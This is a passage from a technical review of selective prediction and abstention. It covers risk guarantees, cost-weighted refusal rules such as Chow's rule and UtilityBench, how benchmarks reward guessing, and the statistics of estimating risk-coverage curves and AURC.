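The molecular result looks better than it is, because the target error rate was only slightly below the model's error rate without rejection. For exact identification, the model's first choice was right for about 13% of spectra, and the algorithm could certify only a small subset. Jürgens and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, since any valid method has to reject most cases when most answers are wrong.

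Dong and Shinnou ran each test on 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves. For Qwen2.5-3B, 34 of the splits produced no threshold that met the 5% target, and the table's figures cover only the other 66. The results also depended on the formula for the bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler alternative, adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta')/2n}$ to the observed error rate. For 299 cases without an error, it gives a bound of 7.1% at 95% confidence, compared with 1% for the exact method. With Qwen2.5-14B and a 5% target on TriviaQA, the exact bound produced a threshold that met the target on all 100 splits, while Hoeffding's bound produced none.

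A threshold is less trustworthy when calibration rarely produces one. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, 14 of the 100 splits gave a threshold for the 5% target, and the average error rate on the test questions was 5.5%. A high-probability guarantee limits how often calibration produces a bad threshold as a share of all attempts, including those that produce none. If few attempts succeed, most of the successes may come from lucky samples.

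The experiments also left out the correction that the paper's theorem requires when several thresholds are tried. Dong and Shinnou argue that they could instead test thresholds in a fixed order, because risk changes almost steadily with the threshold. But that method has to stop at the first threshold that fails the test, and their published algorithm continues through the whole list.

Lee and colleagues ran the test with and without the correction. They had 23 candidate rules for accepting an answer, so the correction allowed each rule a failure probability of $0.05/23$. With a strict target of 0.5%, the uncorrected test certified a rule on all 15 splits but exceeded the target on test answers. The corrected test certified a rule on only five splits and never exceeded the target.

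Their guarantee has a different weakness because its binomial bound assumes the 2,326 answers are independent, and they aren't. The answers come from five versions of a model attempting the same 500 problems, and if one version gets a problem wrong, the others are likely to as well. When Lee and colleagues counted each problem once, every bound became wider. The molecular study may have a similar weakness, since its 17,556 test spectra come from only 2,998 molecules.

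### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, limits the average loss instead of the probability of choosing a bad threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\theta)\big]\le r^* .$$

Here $L_{n+1}$ is the loss on the next case after $n$ calibration cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the average is over both the calibration data and the new case.

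Suppose 100 hospitals serve similar patients, and each calibrates the same software on its own sample of scans with a 2% limit on the error rate. Under a high-probability guarantee with $\delta=0.05$, on average no more than five hospitals would have a true error rate above 2%. An average guarantee would allow 50 hospitals to have an error rate of 1% and the other 50 to have 3%, if their coverage was the same. Because no hospital would know which group it was in, one that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for years has good reason to want the high-probability guarantee. An average guarantee may be enough for a company that recalibrates often at many sites and cares about its total number of errors.

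The method is easy to apply to generalized risk. Let the loss be 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and choose the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{accepted errors}+1}{n+1}\le r^* .$$

With 999 calibration cases and a 2% limit, the operator can lower the threshold until it has let in 19 errors. This allows for the next case being an error too, which would make 20 errors in 1,000 cases.

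The proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. Generalized risk meets this condition, but selective risk can rise with the threshold. With a 20% limit on selective risk, system A passes at 20% coverage, fails at 30% and 40%, and passes again at 50% and 60%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the standard theorem doesn't apply directly to the error rate among accepted answers.

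Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extended the method to selective risk by first rewriting the limit. If $E$ is 1 for a wrong answer and $S$ is 1 for an accepted one, then selective risk is at most $r^*$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[(E-r^*)\,S]\le 0 .$$

Each accepted error adds $1-r^*$ to the sum, and each accepted right answer subtracts $r^*$. The guarantee then needs a correction that depends on how much removing one case from the calibration set changes the loss. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, the uncorrected method's accuracy was slightly below 90% and the corrected method's was slightly above. A high-probability method was much more cautious, and its results varied more. However, the correction was estimated by resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos does not prove that this estimate is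 reliable, leaving that to future work.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that a published rule for selective risk can exceed its target even on average. They disproved its guarantee by constructing a population in which the rule, with 25 calibration cases and a 20% target, has an error rate of 20.8%.

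Their own method starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, then accepts a limited number of further cases. It can be very cautious. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B had an error rate of about 16% when it answered almost every question, which was already within the 20% target. The method still reduced coverage to 77.5%, with an error rate of 7.8%. Choosing the starting threshold for coverage instead of safety margin raised coverage to 99.97%. High-probability tests accepted more answers than this method in 51 of 60 comparisons, so accepting an average guarantee doesn't necessarily increase coverage.

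### What the guarantees leave out

A system can satisfy any of these error limits by rejecting every case. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reviewed existing methods and found that they maximise or report coverage but don't guarantee a minimum coverage together with the error limit, so an operator who needs both guarantees has to test coverage as well as error.

The guarantees also don't limit the chance of error in an individual case. If a system accepts 900 easy scans with no errors and 100 hard ones with 20 errors, its selective risk is 2%, but a patient with one of the hard scans has a one in five chance of a wrong diagnosis. Error rates for known subgroups need separate guarantees.

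The calculations assume that new cases come from the same population as the calibration set. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the old bound may no longer hold, however many cases were used to calculate it. The system must also stay the same. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* certifies a frozen pipeline, from generating an answer to deciding whether to accept it, so a change to any part requires a new calibration.

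## The case for weighing errors by their consequences

An operator can learn from an error guarantee how often accepted answers will be wrong, but not whether answering was worth the risk. A 2% error rate may be excellent for software that labels holiday photographs but far too high for software that sets drug doses. Abstaining also has a downside, because someone else has to do the work or the user goes without an answer. Some researchers therefore assign penalties to errors and abstentions first, then use those penalties to set the threshold.

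### Chow's rule

The approach goes back to Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it has an expected cost of $1-p$, so answering is cheaper than abstaining when

$$1-p<c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>1-c .$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c=0.2$, for which the probability must exceed 0.8. It makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so the system only needs to determine whether it exceeds 0.8. The penalty for abstaining must also be low enough to make abstaining worthwhile, as *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out. With two classes, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so a system gains nothing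 from abstaining if the penalty $c$ is one half or more.

Chow's rule can reject cases that a limit on the error rate would allow. The system with 900 easy scans and 100 hard ones meets a 2% limit even though a fifth of its answers on the hard scans are wrong. If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, Chow's rule accepts an answer only when its probability of being correct is above 0.9, so it rejects every hard scan.

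The rule needs more information than the risk-coverage curve does. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) notes that the rule requires both the loss from each outcome and the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Calibration therefore matters for the rule, even though it has no effect on the curve. A system that reports 0.9 confidence when it is right 70% of the time will answer too often. An operator with labelled cases can avoid this by choosing the threshold with the lowest total loss on those cases, which requires the confidence scores only to rank cases well.

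### Reading utility from the curve

The same costs can be written as a score. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, start from a required confidence $t$, which is $1-c$ in Chow's rule. A right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and an abstention scores zero. The average score over all inputs, or utility, is then

$$U_t=\text{coverage}\times\big[(1-\text{risk})(1-t)-\text{risk}\cdot t\big]=\text{coverage}\times(1-\text{risk}-t),$$

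where risk means selective risk. Utility is positive only if the accepted answers are right more often than $t$. Any point on a risk-coverage curve can be converted in this way, as two points on system A's curve show:

| System A | Selective risk | Utility at $t=0.5$ | Utility at $t=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% coverage | 0% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 90% coverage | 22% | 0.25 | −0.02 |

At $t=0.5$, the seven right answers at 90% coverage outweigh the two wrong ones. At $t=0.8$, each error cancels out four right answers, so the operator would do better to accept only the first two answers. Even abstaining on everything would beat 90% coverage.

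Utility also equals $(1-t)\times\text{coverage}$ minus generalized risk. Accepting one more answer therefore increases utility if its probability of being wrong is below $1-t$, which is Chow's rule again.

Terven and colleagues used this score to compare two ways of filtering the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open language model. One filter used the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, and the other was a separately trained selector. Across two values of $t$, 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised average coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among accepted answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another collection of factual questions, the selector also beat the first filter, but its utility was still below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher. Comparing the two filters' areas would not have revealed this.

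### Why accuracy scores encourage guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. This is the case $t=0$, in which guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such tests help explain why models keep giving confident false answers, because developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

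Their example is a pair of OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Right minus wrong | −56.2 points | −4.8 points |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini scores far higher if each error cancels one right answer. Under that scoring, both models would have done better by answering nothing.

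Kalai and colleagues propose to state the scoring rule in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is 1 for $t=0.5$, 3 for $t=0.75$ and 9 for $t=0.9$. These are Terven and colleagues' rewards divided by $1-t$, so answering again pays only when $p>t$. A model can then guess when guessing is free and abstain when errors are expensive. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. It had scored lower before because it abstained, not because it knew less.

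They also tested whether stated rules would encourage developers to adopt a simple check against false answers. The model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA with and without the check.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
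| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check looks harmful for all four models on ordinary accuracy, but helpful with stated rules. The middle column is a weaker result than it appears, because the models there had instructions never to abstain, so the check picked the better of the two answers instead. The incentive to adopt the check comes mainly from the penalty rather than from stating it. With a penalty of 1 that the prompt didn't mention, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty lets the model adjust, which raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check.

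### Objections to stated confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a required confidence. A model could do well on tests that state one and still guess in ordinary conversation, where it has to infer how much an error would matter. The scoring also doesn't account for hedged answers such as "probably 1912", which may be more useful than either a flat assertion or a refusal.

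Models may also be unable to follow a stated target. The four models in the experiment abstained more as the target rose, but not enough. Without the check, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Wu and colleagues had earlier tried to train this behaviour, but their model's error rate hardly changed with the target.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced that failure to the training algorithm. The algorithm compares several responses to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, the division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a target of 0.9 gives the same training signal as a target of 0.1. He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets, which would otherwise have dominated training.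 As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, which is still nine points below the highest target.

### A separate cost for each question

A single target treats all errors on a test as equally bad. *UtilityBench*, from October 2026, instead gives each of its 15,000 questions its own error cost $L$. Half of the questions have answers and come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The other half lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the model ought to refuse. The scoring is:

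| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Question has an answer | +1 if right, −$L$ if wrong | −$C$ |
| Question has no answer | −$L$ | +1 |

$C$ is the penalty for a needless refusal, which sends the user to customer support or another system. It is 2 in the main experiments.

To estimate how much harm a wrong answer to each question would do, the researchers put together 18,750 groups of four questions. For each group, language models picked the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm if an ordinary adult relied on it, and the one where it would do the least. At least two models judged each group, and the researchers added others when those models disagreed. A statistical model then converted these choices into harm scores on a single scale, with a median of 2, a mean of 5.1 and a range from 0.07 to 105.

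To check the costs, 25 graduate students made the same kind of choices for 1,500 of the questions. The rank correlation between their choices and the language models' was 0.71. The agreement also held among questions from the same source, so it wasn't only due to medical questions ranking above trivia. But this checks only the order of the costs. The researchers assumed a median cost of 2, citing studies in which people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, and nobody checked whether an error with a cost of 100 is 50 times as bad as the median one.

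For a question that has an answer, the expected score from answering is $p-(1-p)L$ and the score from refusing is $-C$. The model should therefore answer when

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{L-C}{1+L}.$$

With $C=2$, an error penalty of 5 requires a probability of $3/6=0.50$, and an error penalty of 20 requires $18/21=0.86$. If a needless refusal carried no penalty, the rule would be Kalai and colleagues' $p\ge L/(1+L)$. At the median error penalty of 2, the required probability is zero, so even a wild guess is no worse than refusing.

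That last result assumes the model knows that the question has an answer. Suppose instead that it assigns a probability of 0.5 to there being no answer. The expected value of refusing is then $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-2)=-0.5$ instead of −2, and for $L=5$ the probability of being correct required to justify answering rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Any answer has at least an even chance of being wrong, so the model can't reach 0.75 and should refuse.

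### GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash

The benchmark's utility score, UtilityAUC, is built like the area measures. It ranks a model's responses by confidence, replaces the lowest-ranked ones with refusals, and averages utility over all cut-offs. It then rescales the result so that 0 is the worst possible score and 1 the best. Scores for 20 language models ranged from 0.635 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.823 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Accuracy predicted these scores poorly. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 both got about 61% of the answerable questions right, but scored 0.820 and 0.748 respectively.

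GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, at 75.0%, but a utility score of only 0.730. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 61.7% right and had the best utility score. The published percentages give these approximate counts:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right | 5,620 | 4,630 |
| Answerable, wrong | 1,680 | 1,170 |
| Answerable, refused | 200 | 1,700 |
| Unanswerable, refused | 4,680 | 6,890 |
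| Unanswerable, answered | 2,820 | 610 |

One unanswerable question asks how best to treat a woman with tremors in both hands but gives no diagnosis. Sol recommended propranolol, an error weighted at 14.6, while Gemini refused to answer. But Gemini also refused to say when evidence counts as hearsay, which has a standard legal definition that Sol gave correctly.

Most of the gap comes from the unanswerable questions. If every error carried the mean penalty of 5.1, Sol would have higher total utility on the answerable half of the questions, and Gemini would have far higher total utility on the unanswerable half. An operator whose users rarely ask unanswerable questions might therefore prefer Sol. The ranking also depends on the penalty for a needless refusal, $C$. It changed little for values of $C$ between 0.5 and 4, but substantially from about 16 upwards, where models that answer more often,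 such as Sol, moved up.

Letting models reason for longer before they responded made them more accurate on answerable questions and worse at refusing the others:

| Model | Answerable, right | Unanswerable, refused | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% → 76.6% | 78.5% → 62.5% | 0.699 → 0.732 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.8% → 75.9% | 85.6% → 68.4% | 0.727 → 0.729 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 67.8% → 75.1% | 84.9% → 76.4% | 0.768 → 0.767 |
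| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 57.6% | 0.748 → 0.691 |

The same four models were also prompted to consider the consequences of an error before answering. For three of them, this worked less well than an instruction to answer only if confident. The models apparently can't yet judge the stakes of a question reliably enough to adjust their caution accordingly.

These comparisons measure when a model declines to answer on its own, not how well it ranks the answers it gives, because the main experiments gave every answer a confidence score of 1 and every refusal a score of 0. In a smaller test on 3,000 questions, using the models' stated confidence instead raised the utility score of all five models tested by 0.03 to 0.07. The main table may therefore understate what some models could achieve with a well-chosen threshold.

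### Equal AURC, unequal harm

*UtilityBench* also contains a proof that two systems can have the same AURC and do different amounts of harm. Take two systems that give the same answers to the same $n$ questions and get questions $a$ and $b$ wrong. An error on $b$ costs more. The first system ranks $a$ at place $r$ and $b$ at the lower place $s$, while the second system swaps them. Both have an error at place $r$ and another at place $s$, so their selective risk is identical at every coverage, and so are their accuracy, AURC and E-AURC. But the area under the utility curve, before rescaling, is higher for the first system by

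$$\frac{s-r}{n^2}\,(L_b-L_a),$$

because it accepts the expensive error at fewer coverages.

Suppose system A's error at place 3 has weight 5 and its error at place 7 has weight 20, and that a twin system has the two weights swapped. At 40% coverage, system A has accepted an error of weight 5 and its twin has accepted one of weight 20. The twin's area is larger by $4/100\times15=0.6$.

The proof shows that such differences are possible, but not that they are common. If all errors are equally harmful, ranking answers by their probability of being right is best for both AURC and utility. If some errors are more harmful than others, this ranking can reduce utility, and the loss has no upper limit as the harm from an error grows.

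Multiplying each error in AURC by its cost only partly solves the problem. The researchers compare an answer that is right with probability 0.1 and has an error cost of 0.1 with one that is right with probability 0.9 and has an error cost of 1. The first answer has a slightly lower expected cost of error (0.09 against 0.10), so ranking it first gives a better cost-weighted AURC. But its expected utility is only 0.01, compared with 0.80 for the second, because it is right far less often.

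### When nobody agrees on the costs

The main objection to weighing errors by their consequences is that the costs are often unknown or disputed. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and rejections may not have the same units. A hospital would have to weigh a missed tumour against an hour of a radiologist's time, and patients and managers may disagree about the answer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids this problem by limiting rejection rates instead of setting costs. AURC, AUGRC and failure AUROC don't require anyone to set costs either, which partly explains why researchers still use them.

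An operator who chooses a confidence threshold implicitly decides how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Accepting answers that are at least 80% likely to be right and rejecting the rest makes sense only if an error is five times as bad as an abstention. If the operator states that ratio, other people can at least dispute it.

A rough idea of the costs may also be enough. With the best threshold for each, systems A, B and C have these utilities:

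| Required confidence | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t=0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| $t=0.8$ | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

System B is the best of the three for every $t$ below 0.75, and system C is the best for every $t$ above 0.75. People who disagree about whether $t$ should be 0.4 or 0.7 can still agree on system B.

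## How well a finite test set estimates the curve

All five views rely on estimates from a limited number of labelled cases. A second test set from the same population would give a somewhat different curve, especially at low coverage, where each point is calculated from few answers.

### Confidence intervals for two points on one curve

*ShiftGuard* gives error counts for a CIFAR-10 classifier that gets 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. With maximum softmax probability as the confidence score, the 5,000 most confident answers include 8 errors and the 9,000 most confident include 283. An exact binomial interval, the two-sided version of the bound in Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, gives the true error rates that are compatible with each count:

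| Coverage | Errors among accepted answers | Selective risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 of 5,000 | 0.16% | 0.069% to 0.315% |
| 90% | 283 of 9,000 | 3.14% | 2.79% to 3.53% |

The interval at 50% coverage is narrower in percentage points than the one at 90%, but its upper end is more than four times its lower end, compared with 1.3 times at 90% coverage. Relative precision depends mainly on the number of errors, and there are only eight at 50% coverage.

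At even lower coverage, the interval becomes wide in percentage points too. Even if all 100 answers accepted at 1% coverage were right, the interval would run from 0 to 3.6%, which includes the risk measured at 90% coverage. The error count at 1% coverage therefore couldn't show by itself that the 100 most confident answers are less likely to be wrong than the 9,000 most confident.

Each interval applies to one fixed threshold, whose coverage can differ slightly on new images. The threshold that accepts half of these test images would accept between about 49% and 51% of new ones. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so a band drawn through many intervals has a greater than 5% chance of missing the true curve somewhere. Neighbouring points aren't separate evidence, because they share cases. For example, the 8 errors at 50% coverage are among the 283 at 90%. An operator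 who picks a threshold because its test risk looks low also needs the corrections that come with an error guarantee.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban argue in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) that risk-coverage estimates are statistically reliable at moderate coverage. This is right in principle, but the coverage needed depends on the size of the test set. They tested six language models on SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, and reported AURCs between 0.221 and 0.228 without uncertainty intervals. The accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test set had about 200 claims. At that size, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so such small differences in AURC can't establish which model is better without a paired comparison.

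### Two estimators of AURC and a lower bound

The weight of an error in AURC depends on the share of the population with no higher confidence. A finite test set gives only the error's rank. Let $r_i$ be the rank of case $i$ from the bottom, so that the least confident of $n$ cases has rank 1 and the most confident has rank $n$. Zhou and colleagues study two ways to turn the rank into a weight:

$$\hat w_i=H_n-H_{n-r_i},\qquad \hat w'_i=-\ln\!\left(1-\frac{r_i}{n+1}\right),$$

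where $H_m=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$ is a harmonic number and $H_0=0$. The estimate of AURC is then the average of weight times loss over all $n$ cases.

The harmonic version is the usual average of selective risks, written as a sum over errors. Zhou and colleagues show that each of its weights is also the population weight averaged over all the positions that a case of rank $r_i$ might have in the population. The logarithmic version averages the positions first and then takes the logarithm, which always gives a smaller weight.

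Franc and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler quantity, the SELE score, which gives each error the weight $r_i/n$ and never exceeds AURC. They designed it for training a confidence score. SELE can be computed by comparing pairs of cases, without sorting them, and replacing each comparison with a smooth function makes it easy to minimise. Zhou and colleagues reply that this simplification is unnecessary, because a single sort is enough to compute either quantity quickly.

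For system A, the three sets of weights give:

| Place of the error | Rank $r$ | Harmonic weight | Logarithmic weight | SELE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1.429 | 1.299 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.479 | 0.452 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| Estimate (sum divided by 10) | | 0.201 | 0.185 | 0.130 |

SELE equals AUGRC computed by averaging the steps of the curve, since both weight each error by the share of answers ranked no higher than that error. As the test set grows, SELE therefore gets closer to the population's AUGRC, not to its AURC. Franc and colleagues also stated that twice SELE is an upper bound on AURC. Zhou and colleagues disprove this with an example of five answers in which only the most confident is wrong. The AURC is 0.457, but twice SELE is 0.4. System B's AURC of 0.324 also exceeds twice its SELE, which is 0.26.

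### Bias and convergence

Zhou and colleagues prove that both estimators' weights are biased in general. For a case with a share $G$ of the population at or below its confidence, their formula for the harmonic weight simplifies to

$$\text{bias}=\frac1n-\sum_{j=n}^{\infty}\frac{G^j}{j}.$$

Most cases get slightly too much weight and the most confident ones get too little. With ten test cases, an error at $G=0.99$ has an expected weight of 2.84, compared with a population weight of 4.61. With 1,000 cases, the bias there is only 0.001.

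The upward bias in AURC as a whole therefore can't exceed the error rate divided by $n$. For a system with 30% errors, that is 0.03 on ten cases and 0.0003 on a thousand. A small test set can make a system look better than it is if its errors are concentrated at the very top of the confidence ranking, because no weight in the sample can exceed $H_n$.

Random variation is usually the bigger problem, and it too is worst at the top of the ranking. Zhou and colleagues' formula for the mean squared error gives these typical errors in the harmonic weights for 1,000 cases:

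| Place in the ranking | Weight | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 4.56 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 7.49 | 1.28 |

They also prove that both estimates of AURC converge to the population value at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$. This rate is about seven times smaller with 10,000 cases than with 100.

Zhou and colleagues tested the estimators on small samples by splitting the test sets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a collection of Amazon reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases. They treated the AURC of each whole test set as the true value. Both estimators came steadily closer to it as the batches grew. SELE stayed too low, and doubling it usually gave a value that was too high. SELE's error sometimes increased with batch size, as expected of an estimate that converges to a different value.

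The harmonic estimator had a larger mean squared error than the logarithmic one in these tests, even though its weights are more accurate in theory. This is probably because the smaller logarithmic weights offset part of the upward bias. Since the experiments only measure how well a small batch reproduces a large test set, they can't show how far the large test set is from the population. That difference matters most for the few errors at the top.

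### Averages, trapezoids and sums

Papers use the same name for areas that they compute differently. *ShiftGuard* averages the selective risks at each step, while Jaeger and colleagues join neighbouring points with straight lines and add up the resulting trapezoids. Some code returns the sum of the selective risks without dividing by $n$. For system A, these rules give:

| Rule | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
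| Average of the steps | 0.201 | 0.130 |
| Trapezoids | 0.186 | 0.115 |
| Sum of the steps | 2.01 | 1.30 |

The first two rules differ by at most $1/(2n)$. The sum grows with the size of the test set, so it can't be compared between test sets of different sizes.

The left end of the curve can cause larger discrepancies. If many answers share the highest score, the curve has no points below the coverage at which the system accepts them all, and the code must fill the gap. Jaeger and colleagues found that the original ConfidNet code let the risk drop to zero there, which makes a score look better if it has many ties at the top. They instead keep the risk constant from the lowest measured coverage down to zero coverage.

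A similar cause probably explains why two AURC values from Abdaljalil and colleagues are too low. They forced two systems to answer every SciFact claim, and both got every claim wrong. Selective risk must therefore be 100% at every coverage and AURC must be 1, but the published values are 0.843 and 0.833. Computing the area with trapezoids that start at the lowest coverage the thresholds reach, instead of at zero, would produce this shortfall.

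Rescaled areas can also be confusing because their directions differ. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, tested confidence scores on classifying sentences as simple or complex in several languages. They note that raw areas under the curve are hard to compare across models and datasets, and also report a version rescaled between a random and an oracle ordering. Higher is better in their version, whereas lower is better in Cattelan and Silva's normalized AURC. System A would score 0.42 on Khallaf and Sharoff's version and 0.58 on normalized AURC.

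The rescaling changed their results considerably. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the raw and rescaled areas was only 0.29 to 0.47, depending on the language. They pooled results from five separately trained classifiers per language, so differences in the classifiers' accuracy probably explain much of the disagreement.

### Tied scores

Suppose system A's four most confident answers all have the same score, and one of them is wrong. No threshold can separate them, so the curve starts at 40% coverage with a selective risk of 25%. A program that averages over every step must still put the four in some order. Franc and colleagues break ties by each case's position in the data file. System A's AURC would then be 0.351 if the wrong answer came first in the file and 0.167 if it came fourth.

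*ShiftGuard* uses the expected risk when each tied group is ordered at random, which gives 0.242 regardless of where the error appears in the file. Jaeger and colleagues instead recommend drawing the curve only through coverages that a threshold can produce.

Their printed code doesn't quite do this, because it checks for a tie on the wrong side of each cut. For the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, the possible coverages above zero are 50% and 100%, but the code records 25%, 75% and 100%. Researchers who copy a published routine can catch errors like this by first trying it on a small example with ties.

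### Rounding that creates ties

Ties can arise even when a model's raw outputs are all different, because computers round the numbers they store. In the usual 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.00000006 less than 1, so the maximum softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 when the largest logit is more than about 17 above the others. In 64-bit format, the required margin is about 37.

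Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they saved logits in 16 bits to reduce storage and the ranking got much worse. They then found that the usual 32 bits also caused errors, particularly for their vision transformer, which was accurate and very confident. On CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was 98.8%, the results were:

| Precision | Confidences rounded to 1 | Failure AUROC | AURC × 1000 |
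|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 92.2% | 69.3% | 7.61 |
| 32 bits | 81.8% | 85.9% | 3.48 |
| 64 bits | 1.9% | 94.9% | 0.95 |

The classifier's answers were the same in all three rows. At 32 bits, the softmax score would have looked worse than the maximum logit (1.27) and the Mahalanobis distance (1.48), but it beats both at 64 bits. A paper introducing a new score for this transformer could therefore have reported an improvement over softmax that came entirely from rounding. The convolutional network was less confident, and its failure AUROC on the same images was 93.7% at both 32 and 64 bits.

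Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits or applying temperature scaling before the softmax. Temperature scaling can change the ranking for other reasons, so converting to 64 bits gives a cleaner comparison. One can also skip the final division and rank answers by $\sum_j e^{-d_j}$, lowest first, where $d_j$ is again the winning logit's margin over class $j$. This gives the same order without rounding large groups of answers to 1.

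### Bootstrap intervals and paired comparisons

The binomial formula doesn't apply to the area under the risk-coverage curve or to failure AUROC, so researchers often use the bootstrap. They resample the test set with replacement a few thousand times, recompute the metric on each sample, and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

To compare two confidence scores, a researcher should compute both on each resample and record the difference. Both scores face the same hard images, so much of the luck in which images were drawn cancels out. *ShiftGuard* did this with 2,000 resamples. It compared maximum softmax probability with entropy and with a fused score that combines softmax, entropy and a feature distance:

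| Comparison | Difference in failure AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minus softmax | +0.0003 | −0.00002 to +0.0007 |
| Fused score minus softmax | −0.042 | −0.049 to −0.035 |

Given the error counts, each AUROC is uncertain by a little under 0.01 either way. The paired interval for the difference between entropy and softmax is more than ten times narrower, because the two rank these images almost identically. This interval includes zero, so the test doesn't show which is better, but it is narrow enough to rule out a difference of any practical size on images like these.

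The fused score is clearly worse than softmax overall, though not at every threshold. At 50% coverage it lets through 34 errors, and softmax lets through 8. At 90% coverage the counts are 286 and 283, so an operator working there would have no reason to prefer either score. A paired interval at 90% coverage would be more useful to that operator than one for the AUROC.

The bootstrap is unreliable at the far left of the curve, because it can only redraw errors that the test set already contains. If the 200 most confident answers are all correct, practically every resample will have no errors among its first 100, and the bootstrap interval for selective risk on those 100 answers will shrink to zero. The binomial interval for 100 answers with no errors extends to 3.6%. When cases are related, such as several scans of one patient, researchers should resample whole patients, because resampling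 individual scans would make the interval too narrow.

Resampling test cases also can't show how much the result depends on the training run. *ShiftGuard* trained one network, so its intervals apply only to that network. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each network five times from different random seeds. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the harmonic AURC loss gave an average AURC of 0.0584, compared with 0.0591 for the ordinary loss. The standard deviation across seeds was about 0.0065 for both losses. Reporting the difference for each seed would show whether the small gain was consistent.

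### What a report should state

Another researcher can compare risk-coverage results only if the report gives:

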